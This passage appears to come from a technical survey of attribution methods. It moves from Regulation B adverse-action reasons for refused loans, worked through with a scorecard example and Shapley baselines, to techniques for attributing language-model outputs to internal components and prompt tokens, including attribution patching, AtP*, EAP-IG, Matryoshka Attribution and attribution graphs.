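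To get usable second derivatives from a ReLU network, Najafi and colleagues temporarily replaced the ReLUs with softplus units after training, the same step that ruined the accuracy of the image classifier. The choice of β matters most when explaining a single input. With β = 100, a unit's second derivative is 25 at the bend and almost zero when the unit's input is 0.1 away. Averages over a dataset are less sensitive to β, because the area under a softplus unit's second derivative is always 1. Interactions also take a lot of computation for images, since the full Hessian of a 224 × 224 colour photograph has about 23 billion entries.

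For language models, *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) combines second derivatives with other measurements into one score per token, or piece of text. None of these parts can be negative, so the score can't show whether a token counted for or against the output. It also doesn't show whether a high value comes from the second derivatives or the other measurements.

Najafi and colleagues' four numbers describe how a feature behaves over a whole dataset, not how reliable one explanation is. But volatility can be computed just as easily over noisy copies of a single image. SmoothGrad already calculates the slopes at those copies and keeps only their average. If it also reported their spread, the result for the rippled line would be an average slope of 1 with a standard deviation of 7. This would show the user that the slope at any one point, including its sign, is a poor guide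 to the overall trend.

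## Reasons given for a refused loan

In the United States, a lender that turns down a loan application has to tell the applicant why. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) has required this since Congress amended it in 1976. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires lenders to give the "principal reason(s)" for any *adverse action*, which includes refusing credit, closing an account and declining to raise a credit limit. A letter that says only that the applicant missed the qualifying score is not enough. According to *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, companies that use machine learning typically score the features with SHAP or LIME and list the top ones, so a feature's negative contribution to the credit score is given to the applicant as a reason for the refusal.

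Congress had more than one purpose in requiring lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. According to the legislative history quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, consumers who learned, for example, that they had lived in the area too briefly or had recently changed jobs could improve their standing or correct a mistake. Congress also expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain themselves. These two aims call for different information. Exposing discrimination requires the lender to name the factors it actually used, even if the applicant can't change them, while an applicant who wants a loan next year needs to know what would change the result.

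The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, publishes the official commentary on these notices. Its *Comment for 1002.9* requires the lender to give reasons that accurately describe the factors it scored and to include every principal reason. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor hurt the applicant. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence", so the applicant may learn which factor counted against them but not which way it should change.

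### Two averages as two baselines

The commentary describes two acceptable methods for choosing the reasons, without requiring either. Both assume a scorecard, which gives points for each factor and adds them up. The lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for that factor and picks the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below it. One method uses the average for all applicants, and the other uses the average for those whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark. Any method with results substantially similar to either is also acceptable.

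Both methods compute

contribution of a factor = applicant's points − average points in the comparison group.

Because a scorecard is additive, the differences satisfy completeness and are the interventional Shapley values with the comparison group as the baseline. The two methods use the same formula with different baselines.

Suppose a lender approves applicants with at least 60 points on this scorecard:

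| Factor | Lower band | Upper band |
|---|---|---|
| Credit history | under 5 years: 10 points | 5 years or more: 25 points |
| Card balance | over half of the limit: 10 points | half or less: 30 points |
| Income | under $40,000: 20 points | $40,000 or more: 30 points |

An applicant has two years of credit history, a card balance at 90% of the limit and an income of $30,000. The applicant scores 40 points, and the lender refuses the loan. Suppose also that four in five of all applicants have small card balances, but four in five of those who barely pass, with 60 or 65 points, have large balances along with long histories and good incomes.

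| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, barely passing | Contribution | Average, all applicants | Contribution | Total if only this factor moved to the upper band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 10 | 22 | −12 | 19 | −9 | 55 |
| Card balance | 10 | 14 | −4 | 26 | −16 | 60 |
| Income | 20 | 28 | −8 | 26 | −6 | 50 |
| Total | 40 | 64 | −24 | 71 | −31 | |

The lender may list its reasons by comparing the refused applicant either with applicants who barely passed or with all applicants. The first comparison ranks credit history first and card balance last, while the second ranks card balance first.

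The last column shows that card balance is the only factor where a change would win approval on its own, yet a letter giving the top two reasons from the first comparison would leave it out. Its contribution there is small because most people who barely passed also have large balances, which they made up for with longer histories and higher incomes.

Acting on a listed reason may also leave the score unchanged. The applicant would still have 40 points after a third year of credit history, or after paying the card down from 90% to 60% of the limit, because neither change reaches the next band. All the slopes at this input are zero, so unlike the contributions, they can't be used to rank the reasons for the refusal.

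### What the regulator required of complex models

A neural network or a large set of decision trees doesn't assign separate points to each factor, so the lender has nothing to compare with an average. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB took the position that the duty to give specific reasons applied to every credit decision, regardless of the technology. A lender could not use an algorithm that prevented it from giving accurate reasons, or defend itself by saying that it didn't understand its own model. In an endnote that named no particular attribution method, the agency described after-the-fact explanations as approximations of a model. It said lenders had to be able to check the accuracy of these approximations, and warned that this might be impossible for less interpretable models.

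A second CFPB circular, first released in September 2023, concerned the wording of reasons (CFPB, 2024). The agency provides sample forms with a checklist, and lenders were not to tick the nearest item if it was inaccurate. If a model refused someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be acceptable. If a lender cut a credit limit because of where a customer shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague. An attribution method can show that a feature had a large contribution, but someone still has to put the feature into words.

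The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on May 12, 2025. They were among 67 documents the agency withdrew that day while it reviewed its guidance. The withdrawal is not necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). The circulars only interpreted the duty to give reasons, so ECOA, Regulation B and the official commentary still require specific and accurate ones.

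Regulation B changed in 2026. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the new rule removed the "effects test", under which a practice could be unlawful because of its unequal effects, narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricted special credit programs for disadvantaged groups. The CFPB (2026) set July 21, 2026 as the effective date. Two organisations sued over the changes on October 29, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. The rule kept the duty to give reasons, according to Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. It also kept the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic, the kind of discrimination that the notices mainly discourage.

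### Reasons from Shapley values

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method for complex models in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), and the bank later applied for a patent on it. The method first groups related features, such as several measures of credit history, into factors that a lender can name in a letter. It then computes a Shapley value for each factor, using one approved profile as the baseline, and lists the factors with the largest values. The model predicts the risk of default, so reasons for refusal have positive values.

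*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) averages such values over many applicants who passed. On an additive scorecard, averaging over everyone who barely passed would give exactly the commentary's first method, so this is a natural extension of that method to models with interactions. The paper also warns that a lender can't find the Shapley value of a group of features by running ordinary SHAP software on single features and adding up the results, because the group's value isn't, in general, the sum of its members' values.

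Shanklin and colleagues asked which choices in the Wells Fargo method the law supports. They favour an approved baseline close to the pass mark, because the letter has to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them. The commentary's first method also supports such a baseline. The bank's researchers illustrated their method with a much more favourable profile, set at the 75th percentile of each feature, although the method also allows closer ones. The scorecard above shows that a baseline close to the pass mark isn't sufficient, since using the average of people who barely passed hid the applicant's most useful change.

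Reasons are harder to choose when features interact. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high card use together add 4 to the log odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value assigns 2 each to credit history and card use, so a letter giving the two largest contributions would list late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the history or the card use would lower the log odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor would. If the card use was a clerical error, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

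A new Colorado law would help that applicant. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) explains that from January 1, 2027, banks there must show customers all the data that AI used to deny a loan and give them a way to correct errors. The applicant could then find the error even if the factor's contribution was too small to be listed in the letter.

Ranking factors by what each would change on its own has the opposite weakness. Suppose the model adds a single penalty of 8 for a short history, high card use, or both, and the applicant has both. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so each factor has no individual effect and would drop off the list. The Shapley value gives each factor 4, which puts both at the top. That seems a fairer account of the refusal, but an applicant who fixes only one gains nothing. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the regulation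 doesn't specify how to divide joint effects, and that a lender who uses Shapley values still has to justify the division.

### How often the listed reasons would help

*Feature Responsiveness Scores* tested this on three public lending datasets. For each person a model refused, the study listed the four top-scoring features and checked whether changing any one of them alone could lead to approval. The checks excluded impossible changes, such as becoming younger. The table gives the results for logistic regression, as percentages of the people refused.

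| People in dataset | Could win approval by changing one feature | SHAP listed such a feature | LIME listed such a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,842 | 41.0% | 22.7% | 7.3% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 0.0% | 8.3% |
| 120,268 | 72.4% | 53.2% | 34.5% |

The study emphasises that in the first dataset, 77.3% of the SHAP lists contained no feature that would help. This figure somewhat overstates SHAP's failures, because 59% of those refused had no such feature for any method to find. Among people who did have one, SHAP listed it for about 55% in the first dataset, none in the second and 73% in the third. Because the model is a logistic regression, curvature and interactions can't explain these failures. A feature can account for much of the gap to the average applicant even if it can't be changed, or if changing it alone wouldn't close the gap.

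Lenders could restrict the list to features that people can change in principle. This restriction raised SHAP's figure only from 22.7% to 29.7% in the first dataset, but from zero to 34.9% in the second, where just 9 of 36 features qualified.

SHAP lists can also mislead applicants about which way to change a feature. In a further test on the largest dataset, a model built from decision trees refused 23,459 applications, and 48.1% of the SHAP lists included monthly income. Changing income alone could win approval in 20.6% of those cases, but in 10.7% only if the person earned less. One applicant with an income of 4,100 could get the loan only by lowering it by at least 581. Another was using 99% of their available credit and would have been approved at 66% but not at 55%. A letter that gives only "income" or "credit utilization" as the reason would lead most people to make the wrong change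 or overshoot the right one.

These tests examined models, so they don't show how applicants read refusal letters. Even professionals can misjudge the sign of a feature's contribution, though, as the data scientist in Krishna and colleagues' interviews may have done with bankruptcy.

The study's alternative is a *responsiveness score*, the share of possible changes to one feature that would lead to approval. On the scorecard above, credit history and income score zero. Card balance scores about ½ if all balances up to the limit are equally likely, since any balance up to half the limit would lead to approval. The score shows applicants which features they could change to get approved, but it can't replace contributions under ECOA, because the lender must give reasons even when every feature scores zero. This was the case for 59% of the refusals in the first dataset, where no change to a single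 feature would have led to approval.

### The European ruling

European law puts more weight on what would have changed the result. In Austria, a phone company refused a customer a contract that would have cost €10 a month (Weimer, *The next chapter on the legal requirements for profiling*). The company had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer demanded an explanation under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union as case C-203/22.

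The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on February 27, 2025 that the explanation must enable the person "to understand and challenge the automated decision", according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so the customer can see which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm alone would not be concise or intelligible enough, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*.

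The Court also suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the person to what extent a variation in their data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. The applicant with 40 points, for example, could be told that a card balance at half the limit would have led to approval, while five years of credit history would have left the total five points short. Neither statement follows from the contributions of −4 and −12. Because the Court said only that such information "could be appropriate", the ruling doesn't exclude explanations based on contributions, but a company that sends only a ranked list of contributions has not supplied the information the Court suggested.

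### "Why me and not the average applicant?"

The best argument for contributions is that they answer this question, as the commentary's own methods do. They give an answer for every refused applicant, including those whom no single change would help. They also cover factors that nobody can change, which matters for exposing discrimination. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest giving the baseline the applicant's own age, but that would conflict with the commentary here, because the letter would omit age even if it was a principal reason for the refusal.

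But the letter is also supposed to help people improve their chances, and Bilodeau and colleagues proved that contributions alone can't guarantee a better-than-chance answer about whether to raise or lower a feature. The lender can also choose the baseline. If it would rather not draw attention to a factor, it can look for an acceptable comparison group in which that factor's contribution is small, and the applicant can't detect this from the letter.

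The two kinds of answer can coincide if the baseline is the nearest approved profile, an option that the Wells Fargo researchers also discuss. For the applicant with 40 points, that profile has the same short history and low income but a card balance at half the limit. Card balance then gets the whole shortfall of −20, and reducing it to that level would lead to approval. But credit history and income contribute nothing, although both count against the applicant in each of the commentary's comparisons. A lender that names only the card balance may therefore be leaving out a principal reason. It would be safer to choose the reasons by one of the commentary's methods and then add the change that would have led to approval, which the commentary neither requires nor forbids.

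## Attribution inside language models

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next *token*, a word or piece of a word. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a *logit*, and turns the logits into probabilities. Researchers can explain a prediction by its inputs, as with loans and photographs, but many want to know which internal parts of the model produced it. They apply the same formulas to internal values instead of input features.

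Most language models are *transformers*, stacks of layers with two main kinds of parts. *Attention heads* carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and *MLP blocks*, which consist of many neurons, process the information at each token separately.

*Activation patching* measures the effect of one part of a model by experiment. It needs two similar prompts. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) uses, for example, "The keys on the cabinet", which should continue with "are", and "The key on the cabinet", which should continue with "is". The researcher runs the model on both prompts, then reruns it on the first, replacing one part's value with its value from the second. If the preference for "are" over "is" drops, the part helped to produce that preference. The second prompt therefore serves as the baseline.

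Every part needs its own rerun. According to Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, a prompt of 1,024 tokens gives Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, 2.7 billion neuron values to test. *Attribution patching* estimates all these effects at once from the tangent plane:

estimated change = (replacement value − original value) × slope.

The slope describes how the output responds to the part's value on the original prompt. If the value is a list of numbers, the method multiplies each difference by its slope and adds the products. It takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes all the slopes at once.

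*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is gradient times input under a new name. The subtraction is reversed, however, so a part that supports "are" gets a negative number here instead of the usual positive contribution. Kramár and colleagues avoid the issue by averaging absolute values over many pairs of prompts.

### Saturated attention

A head determines how much to read from each token by comparing a *query* from the current token with a *key* from each available one. Each comparison gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. Kramár and colleagues note that if only one key changes, softmax reduces to a sigmoid, the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The table compares the true change in a sigmoid's output with the estimate from its slope.

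| Change in z | True change in output | Estimate from the slope |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 5 | −0.0042 | −0.0025 |
| 6 to 0 | −0.4975 | −0.015 |
| 0 to 6 | +0.4975 | +1.5 |

At z = 6, the head gives one token 99.75% of its attention. A patch that lowers z to 0 cuts this to 50%, but the slope at z = 6 predicts a cut of only 1.5 percentage points. The estimate is too small by a factor of 34, again because of saturation, so a researcher who ranks parts by attribution patching may overlook this key. For a patch that raises z from 0 to 6, the estimated change is three times too large and implies an attention weight of 2, although weights cannot exceed 1.

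Kramár and colleagues propose an improved method, AtP\*, which recalculates the softmax exactly and uses the slope only for the rest of the model. Suppose each unit of attention to the token adds 8 to the output. Plain attribution patching estimates the effect of lowering z to 0 as −0.015 × 8 = −0.12, while AtP\* gives the correct −0.4975 × 8 = −3.98. Correcting the estimates for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra runs of the model. The correction works because softmax is the step where the linear approximation fails. The estimate can still be wrong if a later step in the model is as sharply nonlinear.

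Kramár and colleagues also used activation patching to measure the true effects for one pair of prompts in Pythia-12B, a model with 12 billion parameters. Attribution patching gave low ranks to many queries and keys with large effects, and the repair corrected most of these errors.

### Effects that cancel

A part of the model can affect the output directly and through later layers. If the two effects have opposite signs, a small error in estimating one can remove most or all of the estimated total. Suppose the direct effect is +1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, for a true total of +0.1. If the slope overstates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 1.0 − 0.99 = +0.01, a tenth of the true value.

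AtP\* addresses this with a second repair, GradDrop. It blocks the slopes that pass through one layer, re-estimates every part's effect, and repeats this for each layer. It then adds up the absolute values of each part's estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. In the example, suppose the model has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.0, blocking the part's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.01. The result is 1.1/11 = 0.1. It equals the true total only by coincidence, but the part's score in the ranking is now ten times as large. GradDrop needs one backward pass per layer, and because it uses absolute values, its scores don't show whether a part helped or hurt.

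The evidence for cancellation in real models is weaker than the evidence for saturation. Kramár and colleagues looked at three parts whose effects had been badly underestimated before GradDrop corrected the estimates. In two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, which is consistent with cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been among its indirect effects.

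Kramár et al. (2024) found that, across several models, attribution patching beat every other fast substitute for activation patching they tested, and that AtP\* did better still. They recommend using either method to choose candidate components, then checking those with activation patching. The check removes components whose effects the gradient-based estimates overstated, but it can't recover those the estimates missed. To estimate how much was missed, they patch random groups of the remaining components and see whether the output changes.

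### Averaging slopes between two prompts

Integrated Gradients is another way to handle flat regions. Hanna and colleagues apply it to *edges*, the connections from one part's output to a later part's input. GPT-2 small, an early language model that researchers often study, has 32,491 edges. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the two prompts in several proportions, computes the slopes for each blend and averages them. The blends exist only as *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, because no text lies halfway between "key" and "keys".

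If z moves evenly between 0 and 6, the sigmoid example gives −0.35 with five blends, instead of −0.015, and −0.42 with ten. The true change is −0.4975.

The averaging also helps with some ways of measuring the output, such as the KL divergence, which is how far the patched model's probabilities are from the original ones. This divergence is at its minimum, zero, when nothing has changed, so every slope there is zero. Plain attribution patching would therefore give every edge a score of zero, while EAP-IG gets usable slopes from the blends.

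Hanna and colleagues used the scores to choose small *circuits*, sets of edges meant to reproduce the model's behaviour on a task when all other edges take their values from the second prompt. On six tasks with GPT-2 small, the circuits from EAP-IG were at least as faithful to the full model as those from plain attribution patching, and often more so. Circuits from activation patching were sometimes more faithful than both. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), a later study of the parts of models behind inflated statements of confidence, also uses EAP-IG because saturation makes single slopes unreliable.

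EAP-IG doesn't keep the completeness of Integrated Gradients, because it multiplies the average slope by a part's total change, and an internal value may change unevenly as the prompts blend. Suppose an internal value is the square of an input that goes from 0 to 1, and the output is the square of that internal value. The internal value and the output both rise by 1, but the average slope is ⅔, so the score is ⅔ instead of 1. The correct method, called *conductance*, multiplies each step's slope by the change during that step. Arora and colleagues report that the two methods agree closely in practice.

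### The collapse on arithmetic

Arora and colleagues compared many methods by how well they rank a model's parts. They kept the top-ranked parts at their original values, patched the rest, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right answer remained. On their scale, 0 is the preference with every part patched and 1 is the preference in the intact model. They averaged the results over increasing shares of parts kept, up to 100%. The average can exceed 1 because patching parts that weaken this preference makes it stronger.

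The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on four tasks: ordinary addition and sums with months, weekdays and hours. The parts are whole attention heads and MLP blocks.

| Ranking | Addition | Months | Weekdays | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.20 | 1.08 | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 1.89 | 1.38 | 1.56 | 1.26 |
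| Random order | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

Gradient times input did slightly worse than chance on all four arithmetic tasks, while Integrated Gradients did well. The two methods were never more than 0.04 apart on four subject-verb agreement tasks, so the failure depends on the task. It also depends on the size of the parts being ranked. When Arora and colleagues ranked single neurons on the arithmetic tasks, gradient times input scored as well as Integrated Gradients or a little better. It was clearly worse only on a second measure, *compactness*, which rewards rankings that preserve the right answer with very few parts.

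Wrong signs could push a ranking below chance by putting the most helpful parts last, whereas slopes that are merely too small would not obviously do so. Another result in the study also suggests wrong signs. On separate addition and subtraction tasks with a Llama model of the same size, gradient times input scored 0.26 and 0.30, while attribution patching scored 0.95 and 0.94. Both methods use the same slopes and differences, but attribution patching as Kramár and colleagues define it ignores signs. The slopes may therefore have identified the right parts but given them the wrong signs. Arora and colleagues found that the weak methods disagreed with the strong ones mainly about MLP blocks, but they did not test this explanation.

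With five blends, Integrated Gradients scored only 0.48 on addition and 0.39 on subtraction. Ten blends raised the scores to 1.22 and 1.23, and thirty brought no further gain. Five had been enough for Hanna and colleagues with GPT-2 small, so a setting that works for one model can fail for another.

AtP\* made almost no difference in this benchmark, scoring within 0.03 of plain attribution patching on the eight combinations of model and task where the results include both. This is consistent with the gains that Kramár and colleagues reported, because their main repair applies to individual queries and keys, which this benchmark doesn't rank.

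Even exact activation patching gave different results depending on which prompt it started from. Putting one value from the second prompt into the first usually gave a useful ranking, but putting one value from the first into the second gave rankings about as poor as random ones. This would be expected if an answer needs several parts at once, because removing any one of them destroys the answer, while restoring only one does not bring it back.

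### Learning a ranking

Matryoshka Attribution, the best method in the table, tries to learn which parts matter together. All parts start with a score of zero. In each training step, the method draws a random budget k and gives every part a weight between 0 and 1. The weights add up to k, and parts with higher scores get higher weights. A part with a weight of 0.7 takes 70% of its value from its own calculation and 30% from the second prompt. The method runs this blended model and adjusts the scores to strengthen the original answer. Because it uses one list of scores for every budget, the ten highest-scoring parts are always among the top twenty, like nested Russian dolls.

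The first step is close to Integrated Gradients. When all scores are equal, every part gets the same weight t, and averaging over the budgets averages the slopes along a path between the two prompts. Arora and colleagues prove that the expected first update is proportional to each part's Integrated Gradients score minus the average over all parts, with each point on the path weighted by 6t(1 − t). In later steps, the method measures slopes while the parts it ranks low are mostly patched, so its scores can reflect which combinations of parts work.

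Averaged over all 12 combinations of model and task, Matryoshka Attribution scored 2.06 for whole heads and blocks, and Integrated Gradients with ten blends scored 1.30. For edges, Matryoshka Attribution leads the benchmark's official ranking with 5.6, ahead of 1.95 for the runner-up. But its training maximises almost the same quantity that the benchmark measures. On compactness, the two methods averaged 0.48 and 0.47 for heads and blocks, so Integrated Gradients was about as good at finding small sets of parts that suffice.

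The learned scores rank parts by how much they matter but do not measure how much of the output is due to each, which limits their use for assigning blame. Adding 5 to every score changes nothing in the method, so neither the total of the scores nor the sign of any one score has a fixed meaning. Arora and colleagues note that the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues about complete and linear methods therefore does not apply to their method.

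### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced *attribution graphs* in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). These graphs still give each feature a share of the prediction, but they describe a version of the model changed so that a linear explanation is exact.

They first train a cross-layer transcoder to substitute for the MLP blocks. It imitates the blocks' outputs with a large number of features, few of which are active at once and many of which have a recognisable meaning, such as "Texas". For one prompt, they then fix the attention pattern (all the attention weights) at its values in the original model. They do the same for the divisors used in *normalisation*, a step that rescales the numbers between layers. They also add the substitute's errors back in as constants, so that it reproduces the original output on this prompt.

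With these things fixed, nothing between two features is curved any more. The direct effect of one feature on another is

activity of the source feature × a fixed weight.

A feature with an activity of 3 and a weight of 2 adds 6 to the next feature's input. All such contributions, plus the error terms and a constant, add up exactly to that input. This is the same linear rule as the lender's, with every feature switched off as the baseline. The weight is the slope, and the weight times the activity is the contribution. In the graph, features are points and contributions are arrows, leading from the prompt's tokens to the output.

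The exactness covers only direct effects. Each feature switches on at a threshold, so a large change does not have a linear effect along a chain of several features. Because the attention pattern is held fixed, the graph also does not explain why the model attended where it did. Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.9975 and reads a value of 4 from it, and the other tokens contribute nothing. The graph traces the resulting 3.99 back to whatever produced the 4. If a change to the key lowered the weight to 0.5, the head would pass on only 2, but the graph has no arrow for the key's effect on the weight, which is the step that misled attribution patching.

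The error terms are a second gap because they affect the output but have no interpretation. A third comes from the baseline, which gives an inactive feature a contribution of zero even if the answer depended on that feature staying inactive.

The graphs are hypotheses about the original model, so Anthropic's researchers tested them by changing features in that model. In the best-known example, from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), the model completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" activates features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from another prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used the intermediate step, because the graph predicted that specific answer. The result supports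 that path through the graph but doesn't confirm the size of each arrow. The researchers also report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Arora and colleagues tested a related method, RelP, which also fixes attention weights and normalisation but works with the model's own parts. It scored only 0.35 on addition and 0.36 on subtraction, while a similar method that passes some of the credit through the attention scores reached 1.21 and 1.19. This suggests that fixing attention can miss something important on these tasks, though the comparison didn't include attribution graphs themselves.

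### Blaming the words of a prompt

Users more often ask which words in their prompt led to an answer. They then have to decide what counts as the prediction. For classifiers, Sarpong and Commey define it as a single number, the logit of one class. In a language model, the prediction could be the logit of one next token, the difference between two logits, or the probability of a whole response.

The choice of score can change the blame. Another prompt that Hanna and colleagues use describes Mary and John on a shopping trip and breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to". It should continue with "Mary". Suppose that deleting the final "to" lowers the logits of both names by 3. The word then contributes +3 to the logit of "Mary", which reflects that a name should come next, but nothing to the difference between the two logits, which concerns which name it should be.

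Attribution also requires defining what counts as a feature. Gradient methods represent each token by its embedding and add up the scores of the embedding's numbers. The result is a slope with respect to those numbers, but a user can't change them slightly because they can only replace one token with another.

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, use the token's identity instead, and their prediction is the whole response. A token's score is

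log [ P(response given the prompt) / P(response given the prompt with this token unknown) ].

A prompt token's score compares the probability of the response given the actual prompt with an average over every token that could stand in that position, each weighted by the probability the model assigns it given the rest of the prompt. The score is positive if the actual token made the response more likely than this average, and negative if it made the response less likely.

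Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France, and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9. If the other words leave "France" a 10% chance, and any other country would give "Paris" a probability of 0.001, the average is about 0.09 and the score is 2.3. If the prompt has already mentioned the Eiffel Tower, so that "France" has a 90% chance, the average is 0.81 and the score falls to 0.1. In both cases, changing "France" to "Spain" would make "Paris" very unlikely. The score is a contribution measured against a baseline that depends on the context. It measures how much the word adds to what the context already implies, so it can't be used to predict the effect of a particular edit.

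### Adding curvature to token scores

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* takes the probability of one next token as the prediction and responds to flat slopes by adding second derivatives. Its score for a token is

attention share × (0.5 × curvature + 0.5 × information).

The attention share is the fraction of attention reaching the predicted position that comes from this token, traced through all layers. The curvature term measures the size of the second derivatives with respect to the token's embedding. The information term is the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the token.

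The argument for using curvature is that the tangent plane's error depends on the second derivatives at some point between the masked and unmasked inputs. But HETA evaluates them at the input itself, where the function may not bend. In the paper's own example of a flat slope, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) at (0, 0), the second derivatives are also zero, so only the information term could detect the features.

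According to another theorem in the paper, HETA reconstructs the effect of masking better than slopes alone for small changes. This can't be true in general. If the log probability is linear over the relevant range and one token lowers it by 1, slopes predict this exactly. HETA's scores are never negative, so its error is at least 1.

The full Hessian is too large to compute, so the experiments approximate it and split long texts into windows of 512 tokens. The paper bounds the difference between the full and approximate HETA scores by the sum of three terms: the attention that the windows cut off, the part of the Hessian that the approximation drops, and the resulting shift in the model's predictions. The last term is divided by a number no larger than the smallest probability of any token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that number is at most 1/100,000, so the term is at least 100,000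 times the shift, and even a small shift makes the bound very large. The bound also covers only the error from the approximation, so it doesn't show whether the full score is right.

The main experiment on HETA used 2,000 texts. Each contained a passage from a story and a passage with the answer to a science question, followed by the question. Two other language models marked the tokens needed for the answer. Each method's score was the share of its attribution on the marked tokens minus the share on the story. Across four models, HETA scored between 4.25 and 5.10, the next best method between 3.35 and 3.78, and Integrated Gradients slightly below zero. But the shares for each text add up to 1, so if no token's attribution is negative, the score can't exceed 1. The published numbers must be on another scale, which makes the size of HETA's lead hard to interpret.

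In a second test, the researchers perturbed the input according to each method's scores and measured how far the model's output shifted. On one dataset with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, HETA scored 10.3 and the next best method scored 2.05. HETA's formula already gives half its weight to the shift caused by masking each token, so this test favours it in the same way Han and colleagues found for other methods.
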